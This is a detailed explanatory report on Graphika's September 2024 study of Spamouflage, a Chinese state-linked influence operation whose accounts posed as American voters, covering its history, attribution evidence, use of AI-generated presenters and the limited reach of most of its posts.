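# Graphika's "The #Americans" report: Chinese accounts posing as US voters in the 2024 election

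## Spamouflage before the report, 2017 to mid-2024

Graphika's *The #Americans* describes a small set of social media accounts whose operators posed as American voters, soldiers and activists before the 2024 presidential election. Graphika, a company that maps online communities, published the report on 3 September 2024 and traced the accounts to Spamouflage, an influence operation linked to the Chinese state. The set consisted of 15 accounts on X, one on TikTok and a fake news outlet on several platforms. One TikTok video got 1.5 million views, but hardly anyone outside the network paid attention to the other posts.

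An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its basic tool is the inauthentic account, a social media account that misrepresents who runs it. A persona is the invented identity (a name, a photograph, a life story) that an account presents, and one persona can have accounts on several platforms. Operators typically seed an item by posting it from one account, then amplify it by having other accounts in the network repost, like or answer it so that it looks popular. The aim is authentic engagement, which means views, likes, replies and shares from real users outside the network. Attribution is the separate task of identifying who runs the operation, and careful researchers state how confident they are in it.

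### How the operation usually worked

Graphika first exposed the network in September 2019, after Twitter published more than 3.5 million tweets from accounts it tied to the Chinese state. The operators mixed political posts with landscape photographs and TikTok clips, apparently as camouflage, so Graphika nicknamed the network "Spamouflage Dragon". Other companies call it Dragonbridge, Empire Dragon or Taizi Flood. Elise Thomas (2024) reports that the network has been active since at least 2017 in *Pro-CCP 'Spamouflage' network pivoting to focus on US Presidential Election*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation.

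Meta has provided the closest look at the operation's daily routine because it can see data about Facebook and Instagram accounts that outsiders cannot. In August 2023 it removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) traced the same operation to more than 50 platforms and forums, including YouTube, Reddit, Quora and a Nigerian discussion board. Separate clusters of operators, some of them hundreds of miles apart in China, used the same proxy servers and seemed to get their content from a central source. They kept office hours, with posting that rose in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, stopped for lunch and supper, and picked up again in the evening.

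Hundreds of accounts posted identical comments written in the first person, as if from experience. Operators occasionally left a serial number in the text, presumably from a numbered list. They also bought Facebook Pages from spam dealers and often didn't change them, so a Page with a history of lingerie advertisements in Chinese suddenly carried English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, but Meta judged that most of these followers were fake and had come with the purchase. They were from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, which the operation was not trying to reach.

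Butler (2024) reported in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that Google disabled more than 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2023, and that 80% of them had no subscribers. Of the more than 900,000 videos Google suspended, 30% had no views. Most comments on the videos came from other accounts in the network.

Elise Thomas (2024), in *How a Chinese Influence Operation Is Targeting Pro-Trump Communities Online*, blames poor tactics and low-quality content for the failings of this large, years-long operation. The operators used tactics so similar to those of spammers selling counterfeit trainers that X's spam filters automatically hid some of their replies. They talked to their own accounts and seldom to strangers. For several years they showed English and Mandarin speakers the same videos, with a robotic English narrator and Mandarin subtitles,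 which suited neither group. Thomas suspects the operators were bored junior staff or contractors whose bosses counted posts and didn't measure persuasion. Nimmo and colleagues also raised the possibility of a production quota. Both explanations are guesses based on the operators' behaviour, though they fit the office hours and the serial numbers well.

### Who is thought to run it

In April 2023 US prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, over a scheme to harass Chinese dissidents in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group". Prosecutors allege that its members created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites, some posing as Americans, and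 that ministry headquarters chose the topics, including US policy, COVID-19 and the unrest after the murder of George Floyd. They also describe a guide that told new members how to set up accounts with temporary email addresses and how to avoid appearing to be "flooding" a platform. The group allegedly rewarded officers who ran several personas without detection, which they could do without persuading anyone.

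These are allegations, and the defendants were at large when the department announced them. Prosecutors did not name Spamouflage. Researchers inferred the connection afterwards. Thomas judged from the details of the case that the campaign was "extremely likely" to be Spamouflage.

*Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) announced that Meta, using its own data, had for the first time tied the scattered activity together as one operation and linked it to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". Meta did not say that the ministry runs Spamouflage, and as Michigan Public (2023) noted, it did not explain how it had made the link. In 2020 Graphika had not been able to connect the network to any government body, but by 2024 it attributed the network with high confidence to "Chinese state-linked actors", based on open-source evidence and assessments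 from industry partners. Several separate investigations therefore link Spamouflage to the Chinese state, while its identification with one police unit is probable but still an inference.

### The turn to American politics

The network's first targets were Hong Kong protesters and Guo Wengui, an exiled billionaire who criticised the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Its operators began posting English-language videos about the United States in June 2020. In *Spamouflage Goes to America*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) followed one of the YouTube channels, "Malcolm Daly", which had a stock photograph of a woman as its profile picture. The channel posted two feature films in 2016, which drew over 150,000 views, and nothing more until 2020, when it posted 38 political and filler videos that drew 472 views in total. It looked like a repurposed account, meaning an older one that somebody buys,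 hijacks or rebrands and gives a new identity.

That August, dozens of channels posted a video titled "When I voted for trump, I almost sentenced myself to death", the most direct reference to the election that Graphika had seen from the network. Most copies had few or no views, and one had over 14,000 views but no comments. The network made little effort to appear American at this stage. The video had Chinese subtitles and focused on China's grievances over Trump's threatened TikTok ban.

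*Spamouflage Breakout* (Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng, 2021) describes how, over the following months, the operators began to experiment with accounts that looked like real people, including an "American businessman". A handful of posts reached influential users abroad, including the Venezuelan foreign minister. Graphika counted more than 1,400 unique videos in just under a year. It saw the operation as a "cheerleader" for Chinese state narratives about a rising China and a failing America, whichever party was in office. It did not regard the network as a means of election interference.

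That description fit less well by the 2022 midterms. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, found the operators trying to discourage Americans from voting, which CyberScoop (2022) reported as an escalation from 2020. A September 2022 video quoted in The Hill's *Pro-Chinese disinformation group attempts to undermine US political system, influence voters* told viewers that the remedy for America's ills was "not to vote for someone" but to root out the system. The operators had also begun to attack both parties and their leaders by name.

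From mid-2023, according to Graphika, Spamouflage accounts posted more content denigrating individual candidates and casting doubt on the legitimacy of the election, and used American personas more widely. When Thomas surveyed the network's election posts on X in January 2024, most of the attacks targeted Joe Biden. There were fewer posts about Donald Trump, and they were ambiguous. One described him as an unstoppable "anti-hero", which a supporter might well have taken as praise. Most of the material still dealt with drugs, gun violence and crumbling infrastructure without taking a party's side, and most posts got no response from real users.

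### AI presenters and film posters

The operators took up generative AI fairly early. Some of the 2020 accounts already used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. In late 2022 Graphika found two videos from a made-up broadcaster, "Wolf News", with a male and a female presenter. Its analysts first took them for paid actors, but a reverse image search found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos. In one, the man introduces himself as "Mr. Cruise" and says he is an avatar. Both presenters were stock characters from Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. According to Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, this was the first time Graphika had seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and none of the videos Graphika identified passed 300 views.

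Still images followed in 2023, many of them mock film posters that attacked American leaders and policies. According to ISD, they did no better with real users, but Microsoft partly disagreed. In *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, Microsoft (2023) warned that China-affiliated accounts were using AI images in a broad campaign to imitate American voters. CNN (2023) reported Microsoft's finding that these images had drawn more engagement from real users than the accounts' earlier material. It is hard to credit the AI alone, since the accounts' disguise as US voters may have mattered as much as the images. In one of Microsoft's examples, an automated account posted a Black Lives Matter graphic, and seven hours later an account impersonating a conservative US voter posted the same graphic.

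Google found less benefit from AI. In January 2024 the operators used AI-generated news hosts and synthetic voices in thousands of videos and comments against Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. This was the network's largest use of generative AI that Google had seen. Butler reported practically no engagement from real viewers, and no significant gain from AI in the years before that either. The two companies' findings are compatible, since engagement could have improved and still been very low. Recorded Future (2023) had expected better language models and image generators to help the operators improve on their machine-translated text and poor visuals.

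### The accounts that found an audience

A handful of accounts on X that operated mostly without the rest of the network produced the first real change in results. In *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US*, an ISD study of 1 April 2024, Elise Thomas identified four whose operators posed convincingly as supporters of Trump and the "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, a tactic ISD called "MAGAflage". The operator of a fifth account posed as Greek but joined in American arguments.

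Old posts linked the supposedly American accounts to Spamouflage. @WubbaLubbaDub18 started in 2020 as an ordinary Spamouflage account, boosting Chinese officials and smearing Hong Kong's protesters in Mandarin. It went quiet in April 2022 and returned in May 2023, posting AI film posters and criticism of Biden in English. On 13 May its operator replied to the Trump campaign in Mandarin, apparently having forgotten to translate. Another account, @GailS5z, posted mainly in Mandarin until 16 April 2023 and resumed in English three weeks later. Its operator also opened matching accounts on Instagram and Threads, one of the first attempts that ISD knew of to present a Spamouflage persona as American on several platforms.

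The third, @ktwsports, posed as "Ben", a 43-year-old Trump supporter in Los Angeles, using photographs of a Danish travel blogger. Thomas tied the account to the network through posts and images identical to those of known Spamouflage accounts. "Ben" also shared a YouTube video from a browser set to Mandarin, which left the word "from" in Chinese in the post. The spelling and grammar mistakes suggested to Thomas that a person was writing the posts without AI.

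The operators differed by mixing with real people. They joined "follow trains", threads in which like-minded users agree to follow one another to gain followers. They asked "fellow patriots" for followers and got hundreds of apparently genuine likes and replies. They also copied posts that were already popular; @GailS5z repeated one from the large conservative account Libs of TikTok about three hours after the original. @WubbaLubbaDub18's English posts got no response at first. Its operator started talking to real Trump supporters in mid-May 2023, and by the end of that month posts were drawing engagement in double digits. From then until at least February 2024, most of its posts drew double or triple digits. The timing suggests that the conversations helped, but they may not explain the whole increase, because at some point the operator also bought X's Premium subscription, which gives replies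 an algorithmic boost. The rest of Spamouflage was not artificially boosting any of these accounts, which makes the engagement figures easier to take at face value.

The post with the largest engagement figures dates from 18 February 2024, when "Ben" shared a clip from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with the false claim that a neo-Nazi leader had gone to war in Ukraine at the behest of Biden and the CIA. Records showed that the man had been in Florida, on monitored parole. Alex Jones, the American conspiracy theorist and radio host, quoted the post to more than two million followers. By 4 March Jones's version had 365,500 views and 7,100 likes, while the original had more than 416,100 views and 921 likes. A good share of the original's views probably came through Jones, though this can't be confirmed from the figures. Thomas found no sign that the Chinese operators were coordinating with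 Russia.

Without Jones, view counts were far smaller. A post by "Ben" backing a supposed truckers' boycott of New York City had about 38,000 views, and two posts from @WubbaLubbaDub18 about a new Huawei phone had between 16,000 and 20,000 each. The Huawei posts are perhaps more informative, because the rest of the network was pushing the same story at the time. Ordinary Spamouflage accounts presented the phone as a Chinese victory over US sanctions and got little or no response, while @WubbaLubbaDub18 presented it as a failure by Biden and got hundreds of apparently real reactions.

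Posting on divisive subjects was not enough to attract much engagement from real users. ISD also studied a second group, many of whose handles began with "fo", that had switched in summer 2023 to angry posts about drag queens, drugs, guns and Gaza. These accounts also copied viral posts, but their operators argued for reparations for Black Americans in one post and called Black people the real racists in another. They relied on other Spamouflage accounts to repost everything, and as of early February 2024 almost all their engagement came from inside the network. That June, Butler summarised similar observations by Mandiant, which had found on platforms outside Google that a small subset of operators who posed as US residents, joined follow trains and copied real users' posts got more authentic engagement than the rest, mainly on X.

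Nobody outside the platforms could say how many such accounts there were. Thomas had proved the link only because the operators reused old accounts and left the old posts up. If they had used new accounts or deleted the old posts, most of that evidence would have been missing, and the accounts would have looked almost exactly like those of genuine MAGA fans. Thomas also declined to conclude that Beijing favoured Trump, because similar accounts posing as Biden supporters might have existed without anyone finding them. Several days after the study came out, X suspended the three accounts that ISD had named, but it did not make clear why or whether it had found others. Platforms can check data that independent researchers never see, such as IP addresses, but by then X and other companies had cut back the teams that do this work.

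## What Graphika found in September 2024

ISD's study had already shown that a few Spamouflage operators could pass as Trump supporters. Graphika's analysts found a larger set of accounts with vaguer personas, mostly patriotic Americans disappointed in their country. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, called the set "one small sliver of this wider operation" in Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024). He said that other parts of the network were targeting the United States with different types of account, and that huge parts dealt with Hong Kong or the wider Indo-Pacific.

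### The accounts

Graphika describes several groups of accounts that are easy to mix up. CyberScoop's *Disinfo group Spamouflage more aggressively targeting U.S. elections, candidates* (2024), for example, gives a single count that combines the main set with an Instagram account and a YouTube channel that apparently belonged to the Harlan Report, a fake news outlet.

| Group | Accounts | Claimed identity |
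| --- | --- | --- |
| Main set | 15 on X, 1 on TikTok | US citizens, or US-focused campaigners for peace, human rights or reliable information |
| Common fireman | 1 on X, formerly part of the pro-China outlet Deep Red | An American posting about the election |
| Harlan Report | 1 on X, 1 on TikTok; Instagram and YouTube accounts already removed | A conservative news outlet and influencer |
| Abby News | 1 on TikTok | A "pure patriotic girl", later a news outlet |

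Graphika did not attribute Abby News to Spamouflage with high confidence. Without it, the total is 21 accounts, including the two that were already gone.

### How the operators posed as Americans

The operators of the main set put US flags and soldiers in their profile pictures, usernames and bios, and repeatedly used the hashtag #American. At least five accounts claimed in posts or bios to belong to an American voter, a soldier or someone who loved America but had become disappointed with its government. One operator wrote "I am an American" in a post attacking NATO and Washington. CyberScoop thought such blunt labels probably made readers more suspicious, which seems right, since few real Americans introduce themselves that way.

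The accounts' English was often odd. Some bios read "is the present America still our America?" or "is the current president our president?" The Associated Press' *China-linked 'Spamouflage' network mimics Americans online to sway US political debate* quotes a bio that read "Broken English, brilliant brain, I love Trump". Stubbs suggested to CyberScoop that the operators also struggled because they had learned to do this work on China's closed internet and had little sense of how people argue on an open one.

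Some operators invented personal circumstances. One claimed to live in a state where abortion was legal and said they worried about women elsewhere who were "denied their reproductive rights". Another posted a meme about homelessness, called Biden "our president" and promised not to vote for him next time. A third posted the same meme with the words "I have no home in America!"

The most elaborate example came from a supposed anti-war activist whose X account went quiet from 27 May to 17 June 2023. When the posts resumed on 18 June, the operator said the activist had suffered a "depression relapse" and had "followed the doctor's advice and went out to relax". Operators of ordinary Spamouflage accounts give them thin, generic identities and don't explain gaps in posting, but this one had considered what a follower might wonder, or at least what a real person would say after three weeks away.

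Spamouflage accounts usually share the network's own cartoons and videos, which researchers can recognise by their look. The accounts Graphika found still did this at times, but they frequently reposted material from real users, including Trump supporters and anti-establishment influencers. According to the Associated Press, they drew on both the far right and the far left. Reposting gave the operators content in natural English about things Americans were already arguing over. It also made the accounts harder to identify, because a repost of a popular American influencer is no evidence of a link to China.

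The accounts posted about gun control, homelessness, drug abuse, racial inequality, abortion, the Israel-Hamas war, NATO and US support for Ukraine. Some posts cast doubt on the legitimacy of American elections. Biden was the most frequent target, often over his policy towards Israel. Fewer posts criticised Trump and the Republican Party. Stubbs told Michigan Public that the operators increasingly targeted Kamala Harris after Biden left the race. Spamouflage accounts spread an image on several platforms that showed the radio host Charlamagne tha God thinking of Trump as a "fraud" and Biden as a "coward".

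Graphika concluded that the operators wanted to disparage American politicians in general rather than promote a particular candidate. Similarly, US intelligence officials had told reporters in July that China saw no benefit in supporting either side, according to CyberScoop. Graphika's conclusion is plausible for the main set, though the report gives no figures for how the criticism was divided. The conclusion fits the Harlan Report less well, since most of that persona's posts supported Trump.

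### From Deep Red to "Common fireman"

Since 2020 Graphika had followed Deep Red, a persona that presented itself as a "patriotic" pro-China media outlet. Its videos had a red bird logo with the outlet's name in Chinese characters and the English word "sparks", probably a reference to a saying of Mao Zedong. In 2021 the videos were among the content that Spamouflage accounts shared most often on Facebook, X and YouTube. The persona had used five platforms over the years, but by September 2024 it had only two X accounts and one TikTok account.

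One of the X accounts was created in March 2023 and at first posted Deep Red material in Korean, under a Korean version of the name. In late 2023 its operator switched to English and to more general pro-Beijing content. The operator then renamed the account "Common fireman" and used US flags as its profile and cover images. After that, almost every post was about American politics, including threats of violence against election officials, strikes by health workers and the US ban on TikTok. The operator took text and screenshots from genuine American news reports.

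Deep Red, which became Common fireman, was the first established Spamouflage persona Graphika had seen turn into a supposed American. @WubbaLubbaDub18, an account in ISD's study, had made a similar change, but it was one of thousands of ordinary accounts, while Deep Red had a name, a logo and a following of other Spamouflage accounts. The rebranding also makes Common fireman the easiest account to attribute, because the older Deep Red posts had appeared on the same account and Graphika didn't have to infer a connection from similar behaviour.

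### The Harlan Report

The operators of the Harlan Report did more to hide its past. Graphika found that its X account had used three identities in about 15 months. The operators first posed as "Warrior Harlan" (@HarlanManning19), a military veteran in New York who disliked Biden and supported the MAGA movement. Between 14 November and 15 December 2023, they changed the handle to @Harlan_RNC, after the initials of the Republican National Committee, and posed as a 29-year-old Trump supporter with the screen name "Biden Hamas". Finally, as "Harlan Report", they posed as a 31-year-old Republican influencer in Florida.

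The videos were short vertical clips made for phones. They used footage from real American news outlets, with a sentence across the top in black capitals on a bright yellow band or, from late July 2024, in white letters on burgundy. Some also had the persona's logo. CyberScoop compared the format to that of online marketers and influencers. The clips suited TikTok far better than the network's narrated videos with Chinese subtitles did, though only one, which mocked Biden, was a big success.

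Two pieces of evidence connect Harlan with Spamouflage. The first is a cartoon attacking Yan Limeng, a Chinese virologist who claimed that the coronavirus came from a Wuhan laboratory. The account posted it in June 2023 under the name "Warrior Harlan", and the operator deleted it, along with other old posts, after changing the account's handle to @Harlan_RNC. Graphika had previously seen the wider Spamouflage network promote the same cartoon, and Yan is one of the network's most frequent targets.

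The cartoon was a strange thing for a MAGA veteran to post, because Yan's patrons in America were Guo Wengui, the exiled billionaire whom Spamouflage had attacked from the beginning, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. *Oh, the Places You'll Guo!* (Fecher, Reich and colleagues, 2022) documented more than 250 cartoons about the three of them on 465 web domains. Artists had drawn nearly all of them for the campaign, which the researchers traced to China with high confidence, and there was little sign that real users were sharing them. A real user could still have come across one, because the campaign had posted so many on Twitter, Reddit and Pinterest that a search for Yan's name often returned nothing else. It is much less likely that a real Trump supporter would have shared one and then quietly removed it.

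The other trace is the profile picture that the X account used before adopting a logo. It showed a smiling young man, and Graphika judged that it was likely AI-generated. Its analysts had seen the same avatar in a Spamouflage-linked video attacking Biden. (The Associated Press reported that the match was with an earlier account, but Graphika's report shows the picture beside a still from the video.) The face's reappearance on Harlan's profile is strong evidence of a link if somebody generated it for Spamouflage, but weaker evidence if it was a stock avatar, as the "Wolf News" presenters were, because any customer of the same service could have used it. Graphika does not discuss which it was.

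Harlan had the largest audience of any persona in the report, although the published evidence linking Harlan to the operation is rather thin. The cartoon and the avatar suggest a link, and the repeated changes of identity look like concealment. But Graphika doesn't show Harlan exchanging reposts with the main set of accounts, and such exchanges are some of its best evidence against the others.

### Tracing the main set to Spamouflage

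Graphika had to connect the accounts to Spamouflage, and Spamouflage to the Chinese state. It made the first connection by combining several kinds of evidence, none of which would have been enough alone.

Graphika's analysts concluded that the personas were fake based on discrepancies in the bios, stock photographs used as profile pictures, posting patterns and "other indicators" that they did not list. The accounts also posted cartoons and videos that Graphika, ISD, Microsoft and Recorded Future had each independently identified as Spamouflage's work, which made it less likely that they belonged to a spammer or another government.

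The operators also worked together to amplify the same posts, resharing items from one another and from the wider Spamouflage network, and coordinating their posting with Spamouflage accounts on other platforms. It is hard to see why unconnected Americans would keep reposting the same obscure Chinese cartoons and one another's posts.

The accounts also slipped into Chinese. On 20 July 2023, one that claimed to belong to a journalism student with "no home in America" published a post containing only "水电费水电费", which Graphika translates as "hydro bill hydro bill", meaning a utility bill. Someone later deleted the post. The phrase may have been typed by accident, since its three syllables begin with s, d and f, which are next to each other on the keyboard, and a person idly tapping those keys with Chinese phonetic input switched on could produce these characters. Either way, the person was using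 software set up for typing Chinese.

Another operator, posing as an anti-war activist, shared a link to an X community, a group that users can set up around a topic, with a Chinese caption meaning "Check out the community I created". After testing X's features, Graphika judged that X had very likely generated the caption automatically when the operator pressed the share button. That would mean the operator was using X in Chinese or on a device set to Chinese. The slip resembles the one ISD caught when "Ben" shared a YouTube video, and both operators may have missed it.

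The community was called "NO WAR" and had 25 members, including 11 of the 15 X accounts in the main set. Graphika doesn't identify the other 14 members, who could have been real people, more Spamouflage accounts or a mix of the two. The shared membership is strong evidence that the 11 accounts were connected. The shared cartoons and the reposts from the wider network are stronger evidence than the membership is that the accounts were part of Spamouflage.

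Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) divides evidence into technical (such as IP addresses and domain registrations), behavioural (how accounts post and share) and contextual (subject matter, language and who stands to benefit). Graphika's published evidence is almost entirely behavioural and contextual. Chinese text, for instance, indicates what language an operator reads, but not where the operator is or who employs them. Microsoft also warns that countries often have similar aims and that one may imitate another's operation. Nobody has suggested that imitation occurred here, and an imitator would have had little reason to copy a network known for getting little engagement.

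For the second connection, Graphika relied on the fact that it had already attributed the whole network to the Chinese state, drawing partly on industry partners. The Chinese Embassy's spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, told the Associated Press that the findings were full of "prejudice and malicious speculation" and that China would not interfere in the election.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

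Graphika uses each term of likelihood to mean a specific range of probabilities. "Real chance", for example, means 45–55%, and "unlikely" means 20–45%. The three terms that matter most here are at the upper end of the scale.

| Term | Probability | Example from *The #Americans* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely | 55–80% | Harlan's profile picture was AI-generated |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Harlan's operators changed identities and deleted posts to hide links to Spamouflage |
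| Almost certain | 95–99% | The personas in the main set were inauthentic |

The ranges match those in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts. Graphika's analysts assign them by judgement, not by calculation from data. Graphika used the same scale to forecast that Spamouflage and other Chinese operations would "almost certainly" keep trying to influence American political conversations through the election, and would "very likely" keep experimenting with generative AI, better personas and the recruitment of real influencers.

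Confidence is a separate measure that describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. Graphika assigns low confidence when the information comes from an untrusted source or its analysts could not independently corroborate it. It assigns medium confidence when they could not corroborate the information sufficiently or it is open to several interpretations. High confidence requires multiple trusted sources and full corroboration. Microsoft uses similar definitions and adds that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

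ODNI tells its analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Graphika isn't bound by that rule and sometimes combines them. In *#PuppetMaster* (2026), an investigation of a business that sells Facebook accounts, Graphika assesses "with high confidence" that the business is "very likely" a supplier. Strictly, that means Graphika has good evidence for a probability of 80–95%.

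### Where Graphika held back

When the Harlan account was called @Harlan_RNC, it linked to the TikTok account of "Abbey", the "pure patriotic girl". That account later became Abby News, whose bio promised "the news you love to read". Abby News and Harlan sometimes posted identical or nearly identical videos within hours of each other. The two were evidently connected, but Graphika could not say with high confidence, from open sources, that Abby News was part of Spamouflage. Graphika does not report any Spamouflage cartoons on the account, or reposts from the wider network. Abby News could have been a second persona run by the people behind Harlan, or somebody outside the network who traded videos with it.

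Graphika described the four MAGAflage accounts that ISD had found as an "adjacent but separate" cluster because their operators courted Trump supporters in particular, while the new accounts were aimed at a broader audience and appealed to patriotism more than to any politician. The operators of the new accounts sometimes praised Trump but also criticised him, and with one exception they didn't explicitly claim to be MAGA supporters. The new accounts also exchanged reposts with the rest of Spamouflage, which had not boosted the MAGAflage accounts, though Graphika did not mention this difference. None of this establishes that different people ran the two clusters, and Graphika said only that it "currently" viewed them as separate.

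Two weeks later, VOA's *China's influence campaign intensifies as US election nears* (2024) described 10 more X accounts of a similar kind, which its Mandarin service and Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, linked to Spamouflage. "Noah R. Smith", a supposed Trump supporter, had a cover photo with Chinese watermarks and a biography copied from a real user named Laurel R. Smith. Six of the 10 accounts dated from 2015 but had no visible posts before 18 or 19 May 2022, which suggests that somebody started using them as a batch. The accounts support Graphika's view that the impersonation went further than ISD had reported, but they do not confirm its attribution of the 15 accounts in its own report.

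### What an outsider can check

Graphika blacked out names in its screenshots and published no list of handles for the main set. Its download page advertises network maps and raw attribution indicators, but the 15-page report contains screenshots and descriptions instead. A reader can see some of the posts and both Chinese slips, but can't look up all 15 accounts, measure how often they reposted one another or test whether real users behaved the same way. Nobody can recount the 11 members behind the "NO WAR" figure without knowing which accounts they were.

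Other parts are easier to check. Graphika gives Harlan's two old handles and Common fireman's display name, so a researcher can look for archived copies of their profiles. Fecher and colleagues put their collection of Yan cartoons online, and ISD and Recorded Future have published examples of Spamouflage content for comparison. Graphika's *#PuppetMaster* links to archived copies of many of the posts and pages it discusses.

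Graphika doesn't name its industry partners or say what their assessments were based on, so outsiders can't check what they contributed. The partners may have had technical data from the platforms, or they may have reached the same view by studying the same public posts, in which case their agreement would add much less. The state attribution does not depend on these partners alone, because of Meta's 2023 investigation.

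## How far the posts reached and what part AI played

Graphika judged that the accounts "failed to garner significant traction" with real users discussing the election. It published no likes, views or follower counts for the 15 X accounts, so readers can't check this from the report. The judgment is easy to believe, though, because Google, Meta and ISD had reported similar results for most of Spamouflage's output. The exception was the Harlan Report, whose TikTok account posted a video in July 2024 that had 1.5 million views by the time Graphika published its report.

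### The Biden clip

According to the Reuters article *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say* (Bing and Paul, 2024), the video mocked Biden's press conference at NATO's 75th anniversary summit, where he stumbled over his words. Its caption misquoted him so that he seemed to make a sexual remark. Many other users were already posting the same misquotation, so the operators didn't have to invent a story or get anyone interested in it.

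The account had posted its first video only in May. An obscure account can succeed this quickly on TikTok because most views come through the For You feed, which recommends videos from accounts people don't follow. Reach depends only loosely on follower numbers, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026). Klepper (2024), in *China-linked ‘Spamouflage’ network of fake social media users mimics Americans*, called influence operations "often a numbers game", in which more accounts and posts improve the odds that one goes viral. Graphika's Jack Stubbs told Michigan Public that the operators were "throwing spaghetti at the wall", an approach he didn't expect to succeed in the long term.

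Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, though. Bing and Paul found other recent Harlan videos with hundreds of thousands of views, including one of CNN panellists discussing the network's interview with Kamala Harris. CyberScoop wrote that some of the videos had over a million views, but Graphika documents only one that passed a million. Even so, the account had several hits in about four months, so its operators had evidently found a format that worked.

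### What 1.5 million views can show

TikTok's guidance for advertisers, quoted on the software vendor Winnin's help page *What is considered a view for each platform*, counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, with no minimum watching time. In the volunteers' viewing histories examined in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), 45% of views ran to the end and 24% were skipped before a fifth of the video had played. If the Biden clip's audience behaved like these volunteers, about 675,000 of its 1.5 million plays ran to the end and 360,000 stopped almost at once. Because the clip was short and funny, it may well have held more viewers to the end. The view count also doesn't measure how many viewers were American or eligible to vote.

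It is even harder to tell whether the people who saw the posts were persuaded by them. The best evidence on an earlier operation comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They linked survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

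That study was observational, and it measured only whether a post was in someone's feed, not whether the person read it. It also concerned Twitter, where most users saw Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had retweeted them. TikTok's feed may have carried the Biden clip to a less partisan audience, but because its recommendations are based on what people like, it presumably showed a clip mocking Biden mostly to people who enjoyed such clips.

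Short videos can change opinions in some circumstances. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) built a working copy of the TikTok app, recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes each, and surveyed them immediately afterwards. Participants saw real videos by pro-China influencers, real videos from Chinese state media or unrelated entertainment. The influencers' videos made people more favourable to China, while the state media videos made them less favourable. The most effective videos were mostly cheerful ones about how advanced the Chinese economy is. The Harlan Report, by contrast, ridiculed a president about whom most Americans had already made up their minds.

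The Harlan Report's best result, 1.5 million views, was exceptional for Spamouflage but fairly ordinary for a successful TikTok account. Incerti and colleagues collected 3,321 TikTok videos by pro-China influencers, and roughly one in ten had reached 2.5 million views.

### A comparison with the 2022 midterms

Graphika's report gives no figure for how a typical post performed, but one exists for similar networks. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers data on six inauthentic networks that had tweeted about the US midterms, three with technical links to China and three with links to Iran. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) counted 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) had no likes. The most successful tweet had 31,303 engagements.

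The likes were spread very unevenly. One network of 16 accounts, which Twitter's data linked to both Iran and Israel, had about 1.36 million likes on fewer than 25,000 tweets. Several dozen tweets from one of its personas, "Alicia Smith", each drew more than 5,000 engagements. A China-linked network of three supposed Floridians who attacked Senator Marco Rubio never got more than 78 likes on a tweet. One of its operators asked local organisers how to join an abortion-rights rally, then backed out, blaming a business trip. The "anti-war activist" in Graphika's set later made a similar excuse, blaming a relapse of depression.

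The pattern in the three Chinese networks resembles what Graphika found two years later, with one persona getting most of the attention and the others hardly any. But DiResta and colleagues did not attribute those networks to Spamouflage, and a tweet without likes may still have had readers.

### Why most of the accounts failed

Stubbs blamed the operators' English and their training on China's closed internet. He also described Spamouflage to Michigan Public as a "high volume, low impact" operation, which suggests that how the work was organised mattered too. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) offers some support for this. It describes another China-linked group, Storm-1852, most of whose personas posed as conservative Trump voters. The group's operators polled users, answered comments, organised follow trains and made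 short videos criticising Biden and Harris. After the first attempt to assassinate Trump, they immediately began reposting influencers who alleged that Democrats were involved, and four to five hours later they posted their own clips, edited from news footage.

Microsoft judged that Storm-1852 responded to events much faster and more effectively than Spamouflage, which relied on massive campaigns across many platforms. If Storm-1852's operators also learned their trade on the Chinese internet, that background can be overcome. Microsoft doesn't name the accounts, but its description fits the Harlan Report rather well. The two companies may have been describing the same persona under different labels, though nothing published settles this. If they were, Microsoft would not attribute the one success Graphika found to Spamouflage.

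### What the platforms did

TikTok removed the Biden clip in the week before Graphika's report came out and then permanently banned the Harlan Report. A spokesperson told Michigan Public that the company had also banned the other TikTok accounts Graphika identified. TikTok cited violations of its community guidelines and did not confirm a link to China in either statement.

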